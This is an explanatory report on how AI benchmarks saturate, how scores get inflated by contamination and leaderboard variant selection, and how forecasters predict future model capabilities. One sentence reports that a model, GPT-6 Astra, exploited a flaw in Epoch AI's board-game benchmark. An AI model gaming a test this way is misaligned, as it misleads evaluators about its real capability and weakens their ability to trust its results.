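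A score also becomes a less precise guide to capability as the curve flattens. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates this effect for the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4, a margin more than five times as wide. According to the post, its simple method works worst near the ends of the curve, where real scores vary less than the method assumes, so the true increase in uncertainty is probably smaller.

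### MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam

Kaliaperumal compiled the scores for the first two benchmarks in this table. The first score for Humanity's Last Exam comes from the benchmark's paper, by Phan and colleagues (2025). The second comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, and the third from Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2.

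| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| | Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| | May 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% |
| | Dec 2024 | o1 | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% |
| | May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% |
| | Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
| | Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |
| | Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | early 2025 | best model tested | 8% |
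| | 2025 | best model | 38.3% |
| | Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | 74.2% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, flattened just as models began to improve faster. o1 was about 16 points ahead of GPT-4 on the ECI but only 5.4 percentage points ahead on MMLU. By 2024, four strong models scored within four points of one another on MMLU. Stanford HAI reports that changing the wording of the prompt could shift an MMLU score by 4% to 5%, so the ranking of those four models meant very little.

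MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, came out in 2024 with more than 12,000 questions and ten possible answers to each. At first it separated models well. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. But by early 2026, the top 15 models all scored between 87% and just over 91%. OpenAI's year-old o1 was third with 89.3%, ahead of the company's newer GPT-5.2 with 87.4%, although GPT-5.2 scores 11 points higher on the ECI. Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from its index in January 2026, as The Decoder reported.

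Kaliaperumal finds that the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks (the odds of success) on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test, has grown about 5.8-fold a year. Raising a score from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, which would take two and a half years at that rate. Kaliaperumal expects the benchmark to be useful for about two years.

Some of the recent rise may come from how testers ran the models. A coding model works inside a program that lets it open files and run commands, and a better program can raise its score. Stanford HAI's highest listed score in February 2026 was 76.8%, with all models using the same simple program. The July scores of 95% and more come from a different tester. Stanford HAI also says performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but those are percentages of a human baseline, not of tasks solved.

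By July, the leading models scored too close together for the benchmark to rank them, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. On the newer, harder SWE-bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%, so anyone who chose a coding model by the older benchmark would have picked the one that did 15 points worse on the newer one.

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,700 expert-level questions from dozens of academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI designed it to be hard for AI, but the best score rose from 8% to 74.2% in less than two years. The two scores aren't quite comparable because Claude Fable 5.2, which got the higher one, had tools. Tools can let a model run code or search the web, where it might find the answers to a public test.

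The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In Artificial Analysis's runs without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. On the 10%-to-90% measure, models had therefore already covered about two-thirds of HLE-Diamond's useful range when it was added to the index. The reasoning half will probably saturate first, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on it, compared with 58% and 50% on the knowledge half.

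### How fast do tests wear out?

Stanford HAI concludes that benchmarks meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on it. On OSWorld, which tests models on ordinary computer tasks, the top score has risen from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance.

The same report says elsewhere that harder tests often stay useful for a few years, which better matches what happened to most of them. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam was still below 40% at the end of 2025. The top score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, was 93% in 2025, well above the experts' 81.2%, but Artificial Analysis kept the test in its index until September 2026, almost three years after the test came out.

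Kaliaperumal argues that benchmarks are being replaced faster than before. The estimated lifespans are about two years for GLUE, a language test from the late 2010s, four for MMLU and two for SWE-bench Verified. These three examples don't show a trend, since GLUE lasted about as long as SWE-bench Verified. The stronger argument for shorter lifespans is that the frontier's growth rate has almost doubled since early 2024, which should roughly halve the lifespan of any test with a given slope.

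Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found nearly half of them saturated, with higher rates among older ones. How well a benchmark resisted saturation depended on whether experts had curated it, but not on whether its test data was public. Hiding the questions may prevent cheating, but a strong enough model will still solve them.

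### High scores without greater capability

The simplest way to get an undeserved score is to train on the test, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model would solve 70% of a 500-question test without contamination, but 50 of the questions and their answers were in its training data. If it gets all 50 right and 70% of the rest, its score rises to 73%. That can be enough to take first place. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the same web where people post benchmark questions.

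Contamination may distort estimates of how far apart models are more than it distorts their ranking. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses benchmark scores to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of the models, which agreed with the original at 0.998 out of 1. But it changed the estimated yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the estimated fall of 0.73. By the same logic, some contamination might make a forecast of the size of the lead unreliable even if the forecast of who will be first still holds.

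A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble a popular test without using any of its questions. Kaliaperumal says that Moonshot openly aimed Kimi K3's training at agent benchmarks. Such training can produce real skill, but perhaps only in a narrow area. Claude Opus 5 far exceeded the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, yet it was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 on Witness, a separate set of puzzles. Kaliaperumal sees this as consistent with training on puzzles similar to ARC-AGI-3's, but it is only one comparison, and Witness may test something else. A model can also find a flaw in the test, as Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra did with Epoch AI's board-game benchmark.

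Companies also choose which results to publish. In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.6, the cheapest model in the family, GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the older flagship GPT-5.5 on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work, but lost on 14 of the 23 benchmarks with results for both models. OpenAI published the whole set, but a company that published only the ten could have presented Luna as the stronger model. Comparing rival companies' models is even harder. The same table had results for all six models, including two from Anthropic, on only 14 benchmarks.

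### Llama 4 and The Leaderboard Illusion

On Arena, where visitors' votes decide the ranking, a company can test many versions of a model privately and release the one that people like best. Meta's Llama 4 made this practice widely known. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. But the rating was for an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that people couldn't download.

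Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters, and that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as Arena expected. Arena updated its rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Critics also suspected Meta of training on benchmark questions. Meta disputed the accusations, according to Stanford HAI.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), a study of Arena's practices, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4. It argued that a few large companies benefited from being able to test many variants and publish only the best result. These companies also received much more of Arena's data on what users ask and prefer. In the study's experiments, training on such data improved a model's results on Arena-style tests, which suggests that a high rank can partly reflect adaptation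 to Arena.

Arena disputed the findings. It said the study contained errors, that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that the process was not unfair just because one developer chose to submit more than another. It also saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models, because outsiders could not check them.

One way that trying many variants can help is through luck. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and the random error in each rating is typically about ten points. The highest-rated one will then appear about 20 points better than it is, which is almost the whole gap between first and seventh place on Arena in late November 2026. This advantage disappears if Arena rates the released model on new votes alone.

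The other advantage lasts, because the company really has found the variant that voters like most. Arena can reasonably say that its purpose is to measure what people like. Singh and colleagues' criticism is strongest when readers treat the rating as a measure of general ability, or when the company releases a different model from the one people voted on, as happened with Llama 4.

### Hidden questions and harder tests

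Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 partly to make this kind of gaming harder. Version 5 has nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. For the first time, most of the index (60% by weight) depends on questions or answers that aren't public. In one of the new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 from the AI coding company Cognition, models change real open-source software and are graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change.

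Hidden tests make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions, so people have to trust whoever runs them. Artificial Analysis tries to compensate by publishing a sample of its knowledge test, chosen so that models get similar results on the hidden and public parts. Hidden tests also aren't perfectly secure, because the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model.

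Version 5 is also much harder. On the tests scored in percent, the best results in October ranged from 33% to 78%, mostly in the steep part of the curve, where a better model scores noticeably higher. But difficult tasks take experts a lot of work to write, so harder tests have fewer of them. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions, while FrontierCode has 132 tasks, and Artificial Analysis uses 40 questions from CritPt, a test of research-level physics. GPT-6 Astra's 72% and GPT-6.1 Sol's 69% on CritPt differ by about one question.

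Running and grading such tests is also expensive. Testing GPT-5.2 on the January version of the index cost $2,322, according to The Decoder. In October, testing Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $10 per task. AI models do some of the grading, since there is no simple rule for deciding whether a business report is well argued. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to limit bias towards a judge's own model family. When it upgraded its graders in August, scores went up slightly, although the models being graded had not changed.

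Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a fairly clear but expensive way to raise scores, while nobody has an equally clear way to create meaningful tests at the frontier. If so, evaluators may find it harder to keep up as models improve.

### Checking the tests themselves

Some benchmarks contain questions with wrong answers or no clear answer, which limits the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and a model that does better may have memorised the key. When the top models score close to this limit, such errors can affect which one ranks first.

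Stanford HAI reports invalid-question rates from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 42% is probably misleading, because the report's chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. On that reading, reviewers found 21 faulty questions among GSM8K's 50 most suspicious. Those 21 are about 1.6% of the full test's 1,319 questions, which would be enough to affect the ranking of top models whose scores are close.

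The method behind these figures flags questions with unusual answer patterns, such as those that strong models get wrong and weak ones get right, and experts then check them. This takes much less work than having experts check every question. In October 2026, Epoch AI started Benchmark Reviews, a public series of audits of benchmark quality. Another proposal is to run benchmarks more like school exams, with supervised testing, fresh questions and delayed publication of results.

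Fixing a test also changes its scores. When Artificial Analysis removed easy and public questions from its knowledge test and corrected ambiguous ones, models scored two points lower on average.

### Why old and new scores can't be compared

Artificial Analysis changed its index repeatedly in 2026:

| Date | Version | Main changes | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | Dropped MMLU-Pro and two other tests | GPT-5.2, 50 |
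| 16 June | 4.1 | Upgraded three tests, dropped one, changed the weights | |
| 6 August | 4.1.1 | Upgraded the graders | Claude Opus 5, 63 |
| 4 September | 4.2 | Dropped GPQA Diamond, added two tests of office work | |
| 27 October | 5 | Added two tests, upgraded three, dropped three | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

The top score fell sharply from 73 in January, rose by August and then fell again. Both falls happened because the tests got harder, not because the best model got worse. Artificial Analysis described the June version as a shift towards agentic tasks, so the index also began to measure somewhat different abilities. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 63 for Claude Opus 5 in August, but that is not evidence that it was better than Claude Opus 5.5.

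Adding a fixed number of points to the newer scores would not make them comparable with the older ones, because a new test can also change the gaps between models. For example, the move to version 5 widened Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader from three points to 12.

The new version of CritPt, a physics test, has 70 questions, but Artificial Analysis left out 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models can also solve the 30 easy questions, they would score 84% and 69% on the full test, a gap of 15 points. A forecast that the gap will be "under 20 points" would then be right on the full test and wrong on the shorter one, because of the evaluator's choice of questions and not any change in the models' abilities.

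Researchers can use the ECI and the Progress Index to compare older and newer models. But the ECI needs a steady supply of tests that are neither too easy nor too hard, because Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results are between 10% and 90%. A very strong model could score 99% on every older test and still not get an ECI score until it had taken enough new ones.

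## How accurately can the next model's scores be forecast?

Forecasters can predict overall progress fairly well up to about a year ahead, but they often miss the score on a single benchmark by ten percentage points or more. When 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025, their median forecast was within one point on a mathematics benchmark and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity one. Longer forecasts are riskier because the pace of progress can change, as it did in 2024, when it almost doubled. Extending the old trend for two years would have underestimated the best model by about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or 11 months of progress at the new pace.

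### Predicting loss from training compute

The number that developers can predict most precisely is training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text. Loss falls smoothly as models and their training data grow, and researchers call the formulas for this scaling laws. A common form, which Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) take from a 2022 study, is:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

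N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text can't be predicted completely. Researchers find E, A, B and the two exponents by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

If both exponents are 0.3, which is close to the published estimates, using ten times as many parameters halves the second term, and using ten times as much data halves the third. Doing both takes 100 times the compute and halves the part of the loss that training can reduce.

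OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss with a simpler formula based only on compute. According to its 2023 technical report, it fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction, made shortly after training began, was very close. OpenAI also used small models to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, with some success, but said other abilities were still hard to predict.

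Loss doesn't translate directly into a benchmark score because it is an average over all kinds of text, while a benchmark usually counts only complete, correct answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99%, 90%. Smooth improvement on each step therefore produces a steep rise in the score. To predict when that rise will come, a forecaster would need to know how loss relates to success on each step.

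Post-training also makes scores harder to forecast, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's answers without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Outsiders rarely know how many parameters a leading model has or how much data its developer used, so they need methods that work from public information.

### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues tested six such methods. Each starts with either a model's release date or its pretraining compute. They adjust each compute figure to the least compute that could have reached the same loss, because developers often train a small model on more data than would make the best use of training compute, so that the model is cheaper to run.

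Two of the methods use an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score directly from the date or compute. The other four first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it to a score. This measure is either the model's Arena rating or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. Earlier research found that PC-1 accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores.

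In an invented example of the Arena version, the best rating is 1,300 today and rises by 100 points a year, so a straight line gives 1,400 in a year and 1,500 in two. Suppose past models rated 1,350 scored 50% on some benchmark, and the fitted curve gives 38% at 1,300. It gives 62% at 1,400 and 82% at 1,500, which are the forecasts for one and two years ahead. One advantage of the extra step is that forecasters can fit the curve to all models, including weak ones, and need the few record-setting models only for the straight line.

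To test the methods, the researchers took 38 models with results on six benchmarks and sorted them by release date into four groups. They used each method to predict the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table shows the typical error for frontier models in percentage points (root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight).

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
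|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method predicts PC-1 from release date, then the score from PC-1. Release date predicts better than compute because a frontier model's date reflects both growing compute and improving methods, while the compute figure leaves out the methods. This advantage holds only at the frontier. Across all 38 models, release date was the worst of the four predictors the researchers compared, presumably because companies release weak models all the time.

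An error of eight points is less impressive than it sounds, because the test was easier than most real forecasts. Some of the periods the methods had to predict lasted only two months, and each had few frontier models, so the differences between methods may be partly luck.

### Forecasts for January 2026

For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict a model's Arena rating, then used that rating to predict its benchmark scores. They chose Arena ratings because nearly every frontier model has one. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, on which a score of 1 matches a human expert).

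They made separate forecasts for models running in a simple program and for models in the best program anyone had built. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their own simple program and 62.2% in the best public one. The outcomes in the table are the best scores at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reported them.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple program | Forecast, best program | Outcome |
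|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best programs was six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The forecast for simple programs was much less accurate. By February 2026, Stanford HAI listed a score of 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified for a model in a simple program, 23 points above the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that the gap between simple and elaborate programs would last. Their simple program was different from the one Stanford HAI listed, but the comparison suggests that newer models need much less help from the software around them.

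Pimpale and colleagues fitted their forecasts mostly to models from before the reasoning era and warned that the forecasts might therefore be too low. They were too low for Cybench and RE-Bench, but not for SWE-bench Verified.

They also forecast when models would reach certain scores. Their central estimate for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026. The top score in Kaliaperumal's table was still 85.1% in April and had passed 90% by July, so the estimate was a few months early. They estimated December 2026 for a score of 1 on RE-Bench, which was about a year too late. Both outcomes fell within their 95% ranges, but the RE-Bench range, from August 2025 to May 2033, is too wide to be of much use for planning.

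### Extending the line in the ECI

A forecaster can also extend the trend in a composite index, such as the ECI, instead of individual benchmarks. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ECI scores of the 13 record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 and extended it to 1 January 2027. It also gave a range around the line that should contain the next record-holder's score 90% of the time. Epoch calculated this range by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of its data and adding the usual scatter of models around the line.

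The data ended on 1 September, so the models released since then are a real test.

| Model | Released | Line | 90% range | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 166, later 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | by 23 Oct | 167.2 | 163.7–173.1 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 | 174 |

GPT-6 Astra's score in Lee's breakdown was less than a point above the line, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of the range. Some of that difference may come from refits of the index, which had already raised GPT-6 Astra's score by three points. If Claude Fable 5.2's score includes a similar shift, it was only about three points above the line on the old scale.

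A line also can't predict when the next step will come. No model set a new record over the summer, and by the end of August the frontier was 2.7 points below the line. Two new models released within three days then closed the gap.

The range for 9 November is more than nine points wide, equal to about eight months of progress. Converting it into a benchmark score makes it even less informative. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 168 and a slope of 0.2, a model at the bottom of the range should score 33% and a model at the top 76%. Someone who forecasts the ECI to within five points can therefore be off by more than 20 percentage points on a particular test.

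### Extending the line in task lengths

METR's time horizon, the length in human working time of the tasks that a model completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially. Forecasters therefore extend its doubling time:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon had doubled about every seven months. At that rate it would reach about 18 hours by the end of 2026. But Epoch AI had found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. At that faster rate, the horizon would double every five months and reach about 30 hours by then.

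In a January post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, predicted a horizon of 24 hours, between the two figures, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, two and a half times that of Opus 4.5. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the January forecast much too conservative in another post on the same blog, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

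The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR had guessed rather than measured how long many of the long tasks would take a person. Cotra thought METR might struggle to make new tasks long enough to measure the best models at all, in which case a forecast of this kind could become impossible to check before its date arrives.

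The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* corrects an earlier forecast that models would have a horizon about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's, raising the figure to about 20 times. The horizon is shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's. A forecast of "100-hour tasks by December" could therefore be right for one kind of programming and wrong for another.

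### What 421 people expected of 2025

Surveys can draw on knowledge that trend lines leave out, such as which benchmarks companies are working hardest on. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers and followers to make forecasts for 2025. The 421 respondents weren't a cross-section of the public. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

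Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
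| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |

Two starting scores jumped when OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024, while the survey was open. AI Digest updated the reference figures some weeks after launch, and some respondents evidently used the old ones.

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast was off by ten points on average. The Cybench and OSWorld forecasts were impressive in that both scores rose by almost 50 points and the forecasters predicted more than half of the rise. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was less impressive than its seven-point error suggests, because someone who had assumed that o3's 71.7% would still be the record a year later would have been off by only nine points.

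Forecasters had sensible reasons to expect a higher score on SWE-bench Verified. Companies were working hard to raise their scores on it, its tasks suited reasoning models, and scores tend to rise quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range. Epoch AI agrees with these arguments and is puzzled that the score stopped at about 81%. Faulty questions probably don't explain it, since only an estimated 5% to 10% of them are faulty.

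Many forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others said the test was hard but did not work out what the existing trend implied. The actual score came from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of 39 tasks, about eight more than forecast.

Pimpale and colleagues' statistical method predicted that the best programs would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, and the survey's forecasts were very similar. Both overestimated SWE-bench Verified by about the same amount. On Cybench, the statistical forecast was 16 points too low and the survey's was 20 points too low. Averaging the two forecasts would have helped very little on either benchmark. The survey did much better on RE-Bench, perhaps because people could allow for reasoning models and the statistical method couldn't.

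People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Revenue and risk levels

The same people did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, so revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025. Someone who started from $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, at the high end of what many respondents expected, would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

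The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both did. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would reach high, but it did. Forecasters doubted that models could give real help to people with only basic training. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

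The forecasters had long series of past benchmark scores but much less data on revenue or public concern, which probably explains part of the difference. The difference also means that a correct score forecast may be a poor guide to how useful or dangerous a model will be. In Hong's November test on real work, there was a large gap between two models that were roughly tied on the ECI.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

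Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, despite overestimating scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and predicting about $17 billion in revenue. For the end of 2026, Cotra predicted a top ECI score of 169, which was the record at the time, 154, plus a year's growth at the recent rate of 15.5 points. The record reached 169 by 23 October and 174 in November. It had risen about 20 points in a year, a third more than Cotra expected, though refits of the index may account for some of the difference.

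Cotra calculated that a model with the forecast ECI score of 169 should get about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, but guessed 80% because progress tends to slow near the top of a scale. Claude Fable 5 got 87% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Its ECI score was only about 162, so it did better in mathematics than its general score implied. On the hardest tier, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version of that tier, and OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

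Cotra's forecasts for the ECI and the time horizon were slightly inconsistent. At Epoch AI's rough rate of five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 15 points would mean three doublings, from just under five hours to almost 39. Cotra's central forecast was 24 hours, and 39 was near the top of the stated range. Comparing forecasts this way takes little effort, and here it would have suggested the higher figure.

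Cotra also made ten predictions about tasks, which are harder to score than benchmarks but closer to what people care about. In each of five areas, Cotra named one task that models had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published this interim scorecard:

| Area | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
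|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
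| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. Models had also solved more than a dozen open research questions, but it was unclear whether they could write the journal paper, because critics doubted that they could explain the results well enough. Cotra thought models might be able to organise the party but had seen no documented case of one doing so.

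Cotra concluded that models were reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the probabilities have been more accurate than that suggests. They implied that about five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of December. By mid-August, models had done about four and were close to making the four-minute film. Mathematics was far ahead of the forecast, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

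This scorecard has limitations. Cotra chose tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI. Two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the scoring, and their scores sometimes differed. Ten predictions are too few to show whether someone's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time.

### When the trend changes

All the trend methods assume that the future will resemble the period used to fit the line. Epoch AI tested this assumption on ECI data from December 2021 to December 2025 by comparing a single straight line with two lines that meet at a break. The best of 5,000 possible break dates was 8 April 2024. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

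Suppose a forecaster on that day had extended the old line for two years:

- forecast gain: 2 × 8.3 = 16.7 points
- gain on the new line: 2 × 15.5 = 30.9 points
- error: 14.2 points

(The slopes are rounded, but the results use exact values.) If the frontier had stayed on the old line, it would have reached its April 2026 level in late December 2027, more than 20 months later.

The error is even larger on some benchmarks. The record on 8 April 2024 was Claude 3 Opus's 126.5, and adding 16.7 gives a forecast of 143.2 for two years later. The actual record then was GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6. On ARC-AGI, the grid-puzzle test, Epoch AI's estimates of slope and difficulty translate the forecast into a score of 39% and the actual record into 94%.

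The size of the break is uncertain. Epoch's 90% ranges are 6 to 11 points a year for the old rate and 13 to 18 for the new one. The two-year error would be 4 points if the true rates were 11 and 13, and 24 points if they were 6 and 18. The date of the break is even less certain, with a range from March 2023 to August 2024.

That range ends just before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, which counts against the view that reasoning models caused the change. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for time horizons. It dates the faster trend to about February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on it. However, Epoch's method may date the break too early. It requires the trend lines before and after the break to meet, so if reasoning models caused a sudden jump in September, the fitted line would have to steepen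 before then to reach the higher level.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for such a jump. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. To test the curves as forecasts, Epoch fitted each one to early data, measured its errors on later models, mainly over the next six months, and repeated this with more data each time. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best forecasts came from using two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

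Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on one measure or another, so the data don't determine how fast progress will be. The choice of curve matters little three months ahead, but over several years a straight line and an accelerating curve can give very different forecasts.

The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data for this test, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did speed up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The faster trend is therefore less certain to apply to tests of legal writing or business judgment.

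The change would have been very hard to notice in time, because nothing in the scores on 8 April 2024 showed that a faster period was beginning. Epoch's analysis used data up to December 2025, 20 months later. A forecaster who waited for that much evidence before switching trend lines would have been almost 12 points too low by then. It's safer to allow from the start for the pace to rise or fall, and to widen the forecast range for each additional year.

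### The gap that was meant to close on 3 December 2026

Even without a change of pace, a forecast can go wrong if it relies on one index. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), published in June, is a deliberately provocative example. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, took the best open-weight model in each period and measured how much earlier closed models had reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026.

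Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average gap barely changed from just under five months over the whole period, though it grew somewhat on most of the measures. The same company's data could therefore support a forecast either that open-weight models would catch up by Christmas or that the gap would stay the same.

On 3 December, open-weight models were still 93 days behind on the separate index that Raschka used. The flat average was a better forecast than the original line, although it was about two months too high on that index. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its own index in October, so the original line can't be checked exactly, but the rebuild would probably have made it look even worse.

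The 18 measures also gave a clue that the line would fail. On the coding index, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, and much of the overall improvement in models had come from coding. If coding also produced most of the narrowing on the main index, that narrowing was nearly finished by June, because the coding gap had only a month or two left to close.

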